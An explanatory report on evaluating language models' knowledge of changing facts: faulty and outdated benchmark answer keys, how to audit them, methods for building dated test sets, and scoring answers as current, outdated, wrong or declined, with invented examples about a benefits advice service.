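Cleaning removed many of the apparent failures, but the number varied by benchmark. The average model's failures fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. On Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, they fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all those failures were real. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students would need, correctly divided to get 737, then wrongly rounded up to 738. Such mistakes are hard to notice when readers can blame any failure on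 the answer key.

The GSM8K figures also show that models are often marked correct on faulty items. Cleaning removed about five failures per model, but there were 27 faulty items, so the average model must have given the key's answer on about 22 of them. The intended meaning may have been clear despite the fault, or the models may have memorized the answers. Counting the faulty items is therefore not enough to work out the highest score a model could reach without memorizing answers.

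Questions written by experts can have even more faults. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse attributes the faults partly to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question. HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, partly because HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, while the firm's older HLE test was text only. A model that scores higher on HLE-Diamond than its predecessor did on HLE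 has therefore not necessarily improved.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks and sort the 308 issues they found by cause. Faults in the question or its reference answer caused 194, graders that rejected correct answers caused 95, and the model's own mistakes caused only 19. In one grading error, software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

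GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit because the reviewers removed 86 faulty questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it. The reviewers were right to remove those questions, but they had checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. If the model matched a wrong reference answer, that question stayed in the test and still counted as correct. Checking only one model's failures may therefore also inflate its score relative to other models' scores.

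The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, avoids this problem because the reviewers checked every question. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. The repairs still involved judgment, since adding a missing assumption can make a question easier as well as clearer. Even so, the result is better evidence that a faulty key can understate a strong model's ability.

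In the newest of these cases, the models' answers led experts to find errors in the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and OpenAI's Codex agent software, got 49 final answers right. Chandra and colleagues had at first counted several more failures, but when they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in each of those cases. With only 50 problems, marking a right answer wrong lowers the score by two percentage points, so four such errors would have reduced Astra's score from 98% to 90%.

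The exact score is somewhat uncertain. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition. Two prompts left a convention open, and the key accepts whichever conventions the agents used. Astra failed only one problem, which every other model also failed, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording of the prompt.

Once models are as good at a subject as the people who write the answer key, a disagreement between a model and the key is no longer strong evidence that the model is wrong. But if reviewers recheck only the answers marked wrong, the model's score can only go up, and they may be persuaded by a wrong answer that is well argued. This is less likely if they solve the problem themselves before seeing what the model wrote.

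### Answers that have gone out of date

An answer key needs updating even if it was correct when written. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, has a question about which country has the most people, with China as the reference answer. India has since overtaken China, so a model that answers India loses a mark.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common outdated answers are in five benchmarks of factual knowledge. They used a language model to find the questions whose correct answers change over time. On 18 and 19 July 2025, their software searched the web for the current answers. Eight models then answered the questions, and another model judged whether each answer stated the same fact as the benchmark's reference answer and as the search result.

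For each of n time-sensitive items, let y be the reference answer, y* the current answer and ŷ the model's answer. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

- **Dataset Drift Score** = (items where y ≠ y*) ÷ n. This is the share of reference answers that no longer match the facts.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate** = (items where ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y) ÷ n. This is the share of items on which a model gives the current answer and loses the mark.
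- **Temporal Alignment Gap** = (items where ŷ = y*) ÷ n − (items where ŷ = y) ÷ n. This is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its accuracy against the key.

Suppose the advice service finds an old test with 100 time-sensitive items, of which 30 have outdated reference answers. Model A takes the test:

| Invented results | Items | Model A matches the key | Model A gives the current answer |
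|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer still valid | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Reference answer outdated | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 55 |

The drift is 30% and the misleading rate is 15%. Model A's reported score is 49% and its true score is 55%, a gap of +6 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because Model A also gets nine marks for outdated answers.

An older model can gain more marks from outdated answers in the key than it loses. Say Model B also gets 40 of the valid items right, but gives the old answer on 21 of the outdated items and the current one on three. Its reported score is 61% and its true score is 43%. Model B's reported score is 12 points higher than Model A's, but its true score is 12 points lower.

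Jiang and colleagues report drift of between 24% and 64%. These percentages cover only time-sensitive items, which are a small part of each benchmark. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of the whole benchmark that is outdated:

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive items | Drift among them | Outdated share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
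| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The same multiplication converts the gap into a correction to the full score:

corrected score = reported score + gap × share of items that are time-sensitive

GPT-4o mini had a gap of +15.6 points on TruthfulQA's time-sensitive items, and correcting for it would add about 3.1 points to the model's full score. On TriviaQA the correction is 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues also calculate a version that uses the misleading rate instead of the gap, but it overcorrects because it restores the marks a model lost without removing the marks it earned for outdated answers.

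Outdated answers are often a minor problem for a general ranking. They matter far more to the advice service, because most of its questions are time-sensitive and it would rely on the part of the score that the outdated key distorts. On TriviaQA's 251 time-sensitive items, for example, Llama 3.1 8B matched the key on 96 and Ministral 8B on 73, a clear lead for Llama. Against the current answers, Llama lost that lead, with 87 right to Ministral's 94, a difference small enough to be chance.

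### How far to trust the drift figures

The 64% for BoolQ is inconsistent with other results in the study. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive items, and its misleading rate was 17.1%, which leaves 60.7% of items where its answer matched both the search result and the key. The search result and the key could therefore differ on at most 39.3% of items. BoolQ's reference answers are just yes or no, and the model that compared answers may have had trouble matching them to longer search results. Without BoolQ, the reported range is 24% to 37%.

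Those figures are probably too high as well. Three people reviewed 105 search results and judged 89.5% accurate. When the search returns a wrong answer for an item whose reference answer is still valid, the item is wrongly counted as drift. If the errors were spread evenly and none matched the key, true drift would be about 15% instead of 24% for Natural Questions, and about 29% instead of 37% for TruthfulQA. Other errors make the figures too low. The search instructions allowed information that was not the most recent, so the search will have missed some changes. And in a hand-checked sample of 150 questions, about one in six of those flagged as time-sensitive were not, which lowers the measured drift rate.

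Drift also includes answers that were never right, because the study compares the key with today's facts and does not check whether each reference answer was true when written. If both questions were in the time-sensitive set, an answer giving a wrong date of birth would count the same as one naming a former prime minister.

Five benchmarks give little support to Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that older benchmarks have drifted further. TruthfulQA has drifted about as far as TriviaQA, which is five years older, and Natural Questions has drifted less than either. Drift probably depends more on how quickly the facts behind the questions change than on the benchmark's age.

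The models were GPT-4o mini and seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters, all released between July 2023 and September 2024. Current models have later knowledge cutoffs and probably give the current answer more often, so scoring them with the same keys would misrepresent their accuracy more. The drift scores do not depend on which models were tested. More of the answers will have become outdated since July 2025.

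Each BoolQ item normally comes with a passage to read. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o mini's gap fell from +4.4 to −14.9 points, which they interpret as outdated text overriding the model's knowledge. But BoolQ was designed as a reading test, so an answer that follows the passage is correct even if the facts have since changed. The answer key is outdated only if someone uses the score to measure the model's knowledge of the world.

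### Auditing an answer key

Comparing models' answers with the key, as Vendrow and colleagues did, is an efficient way to find original mistakes. It is much less useful for outdated answers. If every model learned last year's benefit rate and the key also has last year's rate, they all agree and nobody looks at the item. An audit therefore needs a separate search for facts that have changed:

1. Mark every item whose correct answer could change while its wording stays the same. A model can make the first pass, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, because people can quickly discard a false alarm but will not see an item the model left out.
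2. Date each marked answer. Record the official source, the day somebody last confirmed it and, where known, the day of the next expected change.
3. Check answers by hand against their sources, including some that every model got right. The reviewers should not see the models' answers until they have found their own.
4. Correct the answer, add a date to the question or drop the item.
5. Rescore every model with the new key, and give the test a new version number.

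In the service's invented test of 500 questions, both models matched the key on 367 and at least one failed each of the other 133. Staff should check all 133, starting with any where the two models gave the same answer but the key differs. Among the 367, they should check every time-sensitive item and a random sample of the rest. If they check 60 of the rest and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the answers in that group are wrong, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If there are too many time-sensitive items to check, staff can sample them and apply the same rule. But if an annual change has made one answer outdated, that is a reason to check every answer that changed on the same day.

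Step 4 depends on what the service wants to learn. To test whether a model is up to date, staff can keep the question "What is the weekly rate?", replace last year's figure with this year's, and repeat the check after the next change. If they want to test historical knowledge, they can ask "What was the weekly rate on 1 June 2026?" That answer will never expire, but a model that knows it could still give callers the wrong rate a year later. If a question has no single defensible answer, perhaps because the rate depends on an age it does not mention, staff should add the missing detail or drop the question.

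Reviewers make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their revised mathematics questions with another team's corrections of the same questions. The two teams differed on only one question, where the other team's expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A second person should therefore confirm each change to the answer key.

A new version number keeps people from comparing scores obtained with different answer keys. Artificial Analysis updated ambiguous or incorrect questions in its own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, removed some items and added others. It calls the result version 1.1 and warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from version 1. The firm's list of the tests it runs, *AI Model Evaluations*, also includes a revised version of the physics benchmark CritPt and labels the coding benchmark SciCode "Under review". A buyer who finds an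 older CritPt or SciCode score should look for a newer one before relying on it.

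## Building a test of facts that change

Even with a repaired answer key, the advice service is using somebody else's questions, and its callers would ask few of them. If the service writes its own test, it can plan for change from the start by storing each answer with the dates when it starts and stops being correct.

### From a dated fact to a question

Staff should begin with the facts that callers ask about most, then add rarer ones where a wrong answer would do serious harm. They record each answer in a row with a start date and an end date. When the answer changes, they close the old row and add a new one:

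| Fact (invented) | Answer | Holds from | Holds until | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly heating allowance | £21 | 7 April 2025 | 5 April 2026 | None |
| Weekly heating allowance | £23 | 6 April 2026 | Open | 1 April 2027 |
| Savings limit for the allowance | £10,000 | 1 April 2019 | Open | 1 April 2027 |
| Boiler grant | Up to £500 | 1 September 2023 | 31 August 2026 | None |

The start date should be the day a rule takes effect. Governments often announce new rates months ahead, and a model that learned a rate from the announcement may give it to callers too early.

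Staff can write questions from these rows with the date stated or implied. The answer to "How much is the heating allowance?" changed to £23 on 6 April 2026, but a caller appealing against an earlier decision may need the rate on 1 February 2026, which was £21. Staff can also include a question with a false premise, such as "How do I apply for a boiler grant?", since that grant has closed.

Former answers help staff tell an outdated reply from an invented one. Staff can also use them to find questions that a model could answer correctly from outdated knowledge. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, give the example of the Emmy award for best drama series. *Succession* was the latest winner when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer without knowing about the latest award.

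The test needs some unchanged facts for comparison. In a hypothetical example, if a model gets 90% of the unchanged facts right but only 60% of the changed ones, its knowledge is probably out of date. If it gets 62% and 60%, it is weak on the whole subject. Part of such a gap could arise because long-standing facts tend to appear in more training text. Staff should therefore choose unchanged facts that cover the same topics as the changed ones and are similarly prominent.

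Every open row also needs a review date. Staff can check annual rates on the day they change and other rules once a month. They should leave out anything that changes faster than they can check it, such as today's waiting time for an appointment. When callers stop asking a question, staff can retire it but keep its rows in case they later want to include a question about the past.

### Questions that people write and update

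*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) used about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, *The Week* and *USA Today*. The team posted the questions every Saturday, and developers could submit answers until the next set appeared. One question was "Microsoft retired its Internet Explorer browser this week. What year did it debut?" A model with old knowledge could answer it, because it asks only for the year the browser debuted. About 12% of the questions, like this one, needed no recent information.

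Over the year to June 2023, Kasai and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 1,470 questions with different sources of information:

| What GPT-3 could use | Correct with options to choose from | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Its training alone | 44.9% | 15.3% |
| Wikipedia as of December 2018 | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| Current news articles from a Google search | 66.5% | 34.6% |

Documents helped only if they were current. The closed-book score also fell from 44.9% to 15.3% when the answer options were removed, which suggests that GPT-3 had got many answers right by elimination or guessing. Some of the fall comes from stricter marking, because written answers had to match the reference answer exactly. Even so, a test of current knowledge should require written answers where possible. Kasai and colleagues themselves answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly using Google.

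RealTime QA is no longer updated because of the cost of the manual work, according to *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can still use the old results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page has item-by-item answers from 94 systems and lists the benchmark as saturated.

FreshQA, a benchmark from Vu and colleagues, keeps the same questions and updates their answers. It has 600 questions in four groups. The answers in one group almost never change, those in another change over several years, and those in a third change within a year. Questions in the fourth group have false premises. One fast-changing question asks for Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor, which was *Babylon* when it was written. The researchers left out questions whose answers were likely to change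 more than once a week, and gave each remaining question an expected date for its next review.

A question's group can change as well as its answer, so both need reviewing. A question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023, but it would become a fast-changing question if he married again.

In April 2023, the models' overall accuracy on FreshQA ranged from 0.8% to 46.4% when only the main answer had to be right. GPT-4, generally the best model on fast-changing questions, answered no more than 15% of them correctly. Larger models did not reliably do better on these questions. This is what one would expect if the models lacked the necessary information.

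The project promised weekly updates on its page, *FreshLLMs*, and kept links there to older editions. A copy of that page on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, lists 6 May 2025 as the latest edition, with the next due a week later. The copy may lag behind the original, so it does not prove that updates stopped. Anyone reading a recent FreshQA score should check which edition it is based on.

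### Questions from two copies of a database

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) replaces human question writers with software that looks for changes in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Wikidata stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The software turns them into questions as follows:

1. It compares two copies of Wikidata, such as those from May and August 2025, and keeps each triple that is new or has a different object. An example is (ICLR2026, country, Brazil), about an AI research conference.
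2. It discards relations that make poor questions, such as images and official websites. It also removes subjects with ambiguous names, incomplete records, and statements that are contradictory or no longer valid.
3. It asks the later copy for every country linked to ICLR2026. If the query returns exactly one, the triple can become a question.
4. For a harder question, it combines conditions until only one answer fits. One example asks which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. At the hardest level, the software replaces a detail with a vaguer one, such as "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another link.
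5. It puts the query into words, giving "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?" It then repeats the query on the later copy and records which copies it used.

The query in step 3 checks that Wikidata contains only one answer. It cannot detect a wrong answer, or a second correct answer that nobody has entered. Wikidata's editors may also add a fact years after it became true. If somebody entered the name of a 1990s mayor in July 2025, the comparison would treat that fact as new. Five researchers with the relevant training reviewed the finished set of 600 questions, and the advice service would need a similar check.

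Half the questions came from changes in late 2021, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from changes in mid-2025, after their training. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, did much worse on the newer half:

| How Qwen2.5-14B answered | 2021 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| From training alone | 20.9% | 7.0% |
| With retrieved passages | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| After training to use a search engine | 54.8% | 28.4% |

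Outdated knowledge could explain the fall in the first row. But scores were also half as high on the 2025 questions as on the 2021 ones when the model could look things up, so the 2025 questions were probably harder to research. The paper acknowledges that the two sets may differ in difficulty, and suggests that search engines return little about new or obscure subjects. It also concludes that retrieval helped more on the 2025 questions, which is true only in relative terms. Retrieved passages multiplied this model's score by 3.8 on the 2025 questions and by 2.5 on the 2021 ones, but added 20 points on the 2025 questions and 32 on the 2021 ones.

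A cleaner comparison would ask about the same fact at two dates, such as last year's heating allowance and this year's, so that the topic and wording stay almost the same. The 2025 questions are also becoming less useful as a test of new knowledge, because a model trained in 2026 may know where the 2025 conference took place.

### Queries to a database of dated facts

An organisation that already stores facts with their dates can generate questions directly from them. Kim and colleagues' TDBench method does this with database queries. One of its tables lists countries' leaders, with columns for country, role, name, and the start and end of each term.

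The software first needs a rule about which columns determine the answer. Here, a country and a role determine one name at any given time, so the country and role go into the question and the name becomes the answer. The software then adds a condition on time. It can choose from 13 ways in which two periods may relate, such as one ending before the other begins or both covering exactly the same days. Slightly simplified, one resulting query is:

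```
SELECT end, name
FROM Leader
WHERE role = 'President' AND country = 'Brazil'
  AND end = date('2019-05-01', '-4 month')
```

The last line subtracts four months from 1 May 2019, which gives 1 January 2019. The database returns Michel Temer, the president of Brazil whose term ended on that day, along with the date. GPT-4o then writes a question asking which president's term ended "exactly four months before May 1, 2019". A model under test must give the name and the date it relied on.

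For a question about the current president, the query selects the row with no end date. After an election, the database's owner enters an end date in that row and adds a new row, which automatically updates the answer to every question about the current president.

The answers are as accurate as the database, but the questions can still be wrong. GPT-4o translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so about one question in 12 may not match its answer. Staff would need to read the questions before using them.

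Kim and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from 2024. On current facts from Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2% of the time. Requiring the right dates also changed the ranking. GPT-4o led Llama 3.1 70B by 73.9% to 64.6% on answers alone, but Llama led by 56.7% to 48.8% when the dates also had to be right. The model that checked the dates was right 91.1% of the time, so some of these differences may be grading errors.

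Someone can know who holds an office but misremember when the term began, so a wrong date does not prove the answer was a guess. In the advice service, though, the date often determines the answer. For example, a caller who claimed in March needs to know the rate that applied then.

When a query returns no rows, the question made from it has no correct name as its answer. GPT-4o recognised 62.4% of these questions as unanswerable and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%, even when given relevant database rows. The service could use the same method to ask about the boiler grant on a date after it closed.

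### Invented worlds

Real facts eventually enter the training data of later models. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using invented events set in 2030 to 2035. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, has 41 sets of connected facts about disasters, sports seasons, elections and other events. In one, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. Simple items test a single fact, such as the wind speed, while harder ones test a chain of facts or an event's likely consequences.

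The researchers invented Typhoon Kael, so no model could have learned about it beforehand. The tester supplies such facts, either in the prompt or through extra training, and measures how well the model uses them. In a test with 542 new facts, small models given facts in the prompt answered about 91% of single-fact questions correctly, but only 33% of questions about consequences. The researchers' own training method, Synapse, scored about 14 points higher overall. It did worse on single facts, especially exact numbers, until the researchers also put ten relevant facts in the prompt.

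Inventing a consistent world took Zheng and colleagues about 350 hours. They threw out more than a quarter of the generated events and corrected 35% of the people, places and other entities in the rest, fixing problems such as duplicate coaches and impossible tournament brackets. Updating the test is easier, because software can move all the dates forward or reshuffle the winners and locations. These changes also make it harder for a model to benefit from having seen an earlier version.

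The advice service could invent a benefit, give a model a page of guidance about it, then change the rate on the page and see whether the model's answers change to match. This would test whether the model uses the guidance it receives, but not whether it knows any real rates.

The four approaches would therefore have different uses in the service:

| Source of questions | Work at each update | Fault to look for | Use in the advice service |
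|---|---|---|---|
| People, as in RealTime QA and FreshQA | Write new questions or look up every answer again | Answers that nobody has checked recently | Rules that are hard to reduce to a table |
| Two copies of a database, as in *LiveSearchBench* | Compare the copies and review the changes | Old facts that someone has just entered | Finding guidance that changed this month |
| Dated rows, as in TDBench | Close old rows and add new ones | Questions that do not match their queries | Rates, thresholds and deadlines |
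| Invented events, as in ParallelEvents | Change the dates or other details | Facts that contradict each other | Checking that a model follows supplied guidance |

### Questions about events not yet decided

A tester can also ask about real events that have not happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up entirely of such questions. A model cannot have learned the answers, because they do not exist when it forecasts.

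Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, including one about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The model gives a probability, and the benchmark's operators wait for the outcome. They then calculate

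Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The public leaderboard now uses a reversed scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains.

These scores measure judgement as well as knowledge. A forecaster who knows that McIntosh holds the record still has to estimate the chance that somebody will break it. ForecastBench supplies the current record holder or latest statistic with each software-generated question, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence that the model already knew those facts. On market questions, some models could see the market's forecast and copied it. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

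Models have recently matched expert forecasters or come very close. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A system from Cassi AI ranked first among AI entries on the main leaderboard and above the superforecasters on market questions.

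The superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human performance they are compared with stays fixed. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' firm and has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

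*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares people and AI systems more directly. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same questions. The professionals scored 0.26 points more per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four of them beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led the AI team by about 20 points.

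The advice service can't tell from either result whether a model will give the current heating allowance correctly. But it can borrow the idea of writing a question before its answer exists. Staff could prepare one about next April's rate and put it to models with web search on the day the government announces the figure, when no model could have learned the official answer in training.

Testers who don't want to wait for new events sometimes use past events from after a model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information about the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways. They also question how well scores on forecasting tests predict real forecasting performance.

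### Comparing scores when the questions change

If the advice service updates its test twice a year, it will need to run the old model on each new edition, like any operator who replaces questions:

| Invented results, with current guidance supplied | April edition | October edition |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 78% |
| Model C, released in September | Not tested | 82% |

On the October questions, Model C scored four points higher than Model A. Comparing Model C's October score with Model A's April score would make Model C look two points worse, because the October edition was six points harder for Model A, apart from chance variation.

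Both models in this example could read the current guidance. In a closed-book test, Model A would also lose marks because its knowledge was out of date, and staff could wrongly blame that loss on harder questions. If staff want to know how out of date the model's knowledge is, they should report the closed-book result separately.

Companies sometimes withdraw old models, so staff should also keep some of the same questions from one edition to the next. If 100 questions appear in both April and October with the same correct answers, staff can compare Model A's stored results on them with Model C's new ones. The comparison covers only facts that did not change, and the shared questions have had longer to leak. Staff could limit the leakage by replacing some of the shared questions each time.

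When two models have no questions in common, other models can provide a link between them. For its software-generated questions, ForecastBench uses a statistical model that can be written roughly as

Brier score of forecaster i on question j ≈ effect of forecaster i + difficulty of question j

The software estimates both effects from all the forecasts together. A forecaster with a poor score on hard questions can therefore rank above one with a better score on easy questions. For market questions, the operators estimate difficulty from the error in the market's forecast.

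This adjustment becomes less certain when forecasters have answered fewer of the same questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues describe that comparison as fully extrapolated through other models. Each intermediate comparison adds chance error.

The formula also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters worry that many questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data more than judgement. If such questions become more common, AI systems could improve their scores relative to people's without getting better at forecasting.

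Each score should include the dates of the edition and the run. Kasai and colleagues found that their search-based system did well for about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then substantially worse as the search results changed. They allow a new system to be compared with old submissions only if it uses information that was available while the original submission window was open. The advice service could follow the same rule by saving a copy of its guidance with each edition.

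Some tests generate new questions for every run. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark that tests whether models make up answers, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this makes results harder to reproduce and say that scores should vary little between versions. The service can check this by generating two versions on the same day and testing one model on both. With 500 independent questions in each version and scores near 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than five percentage points only about one time in 20. A larger gap would suggest that one version is harder, and staff should then compare models only on the same version.

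## Scoring answers about changing facts, with and without web search

If staff mark each answer only as right or wrong, a test of changing facts can mislead even when its questions are current and its answer key is sound. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 200 questions correctly. On the other 150, one gives last year's figure and the other says it doesn't know. Both score 25%, but the first would mislead 150 callers, while the second would leave them to ask an adviser.

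### Four classes of answer

Staff can keep these cases apart by sorting every answer into one of four classes:

- **Current:** the answer in force on the date the question is about.
- **Outdated:** an earlier answer to the same question.
- **Otherwise wrong:** any other incorrect answer, such as an invented figure or another country's rule.
- **Declined:** no answer, for example because the model refers the caller to an adviser.

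They should put the same questions to the model closed-book, closed-book with today's date in the question, and with search on. Here are invented results for 200 facts that have changed:

| How Model A answered (invented) | Current | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 50 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Closed-book, with the date | 74 | 62 | 26 | 38 |
| With search | 150 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

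Without search, Model A answered 160 questions, 31% of them correctly. Of its 110 wrong answers, 90 were outdated, so its main problem is old knowledge, which search should fix. Adding the date increased the number of current answers by 24, probably because Model A had learned some of the new facts but did not use them by default. With search, it answered 180 questions, 83% of them correctly. It still gave 20 outdated answers, although it could have looked up the current ones.

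These totals do not show whether search made any correct answers wrong. Search added 100 current answers on balance, but it could have done so by correcting 106 answers and making six correct ones wrong. Staff need to compare the results question by question to find out. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, found such losses when they gave three older open models Wikipedia text that often contained several versions of a fact. The models still got only 76% to 92% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory right, depending on the model and how it received the text.

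### What closed-book tests have found

TempoMed-Bench applies a similar classification to medicine. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built its 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that had replaced earlier versions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong ones and "I don't know". The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5 but none of today's leading models. Four of them show why the classes matter:

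| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong options | Declined | Unreadable | Current, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 31.6% | 0.0% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% | 83% |

Llama 3.1 8B scores ten points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy. But it chose a wrong option on 39% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o declined to answer more than a third of them. A service with advisers ready to take over the declined questions could reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

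Llama also chose the outdated option 25% of the time and each of the other two wrong options about 7%. A model that was guessing would have spread its mistakes more evenly. The likely reason is outdated knowledge, although an outdated recommendation may also be more plausible than a made-up one.

Multiple-choice results can make a model look more current than it is. evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark, has 922 questions drawn from date-stamped updates by two cloud computing services and the World Health Organization. Models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words, according to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026). They also scored 6% to 31% lower on changed facts than on unchanged ones. The results predate today's leading models, but they are another reason to score written answers.

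*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are visibly less sure of their outdated answers, using 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company. The six models tested were fairly small open ones with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so again none of the current leaders was included. The study separated answers that had once been true from names that appeared nowhere in the record. For example, when asked who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named someone who had never held the job, according to the data.

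On average, the models were most certain of correct answers, less certain of outdated ones and least certain of invented ones. But the levels of certainty overlapped too much to provide a useful warning. When the researchers flagged the answers with the highest uncertainty, they missed 55% of the outdated ones, and the models were more confident in 31% of outdated answers than in the typical correct answer. Standard measures of confidence were little better than chance at detecting that a fact had changed.

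Elbadry and colleagues did better with a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, it ranked the changed one as more likely to have changed 89% of the time on average. The researchers had to train it on examples of changed facts, and it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. The advice service therefore can't rely on Model A to sound unsure when its figure is out of date.

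### Why the stated cutoff is a poor guide

Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff, but the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model knows a particular subject, is often earlier. This is partly because people keep writing about a change for years after it happens, so the training data of a model built soon afterwards includes little of that text. Even a recent copy of the web also consists largely of older pages, which repeat the old fact many times.

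In TempoMed-Bench, accuracy on current recommendations declined gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping sharply at the stated cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in training text. The multiple-choice format may also have made the decline more gradual, because a model can sometimes infer a new recommendation from the research that led to it.

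The advice service can look for the same pattern by sorting its results by the date of each change. Suppose that Model A's developer states a cutoff at the end of 2025:

| When the fact changed (invented) | Facts | Current | Outdated | Otherwise wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 30 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 2025 | 70 | 17 | 35 | 8 | 10 |
| 2026 | 80 | 3 | 43 | 9 | 25 |

Model A gave the current answer for 60% of the facts that changed in 2024 but only 24% of those that changed in 2025, although all of these changes came before its stated cutoff. The three correct answers for 2026 could be lucky guesses or rates that the government announced early.

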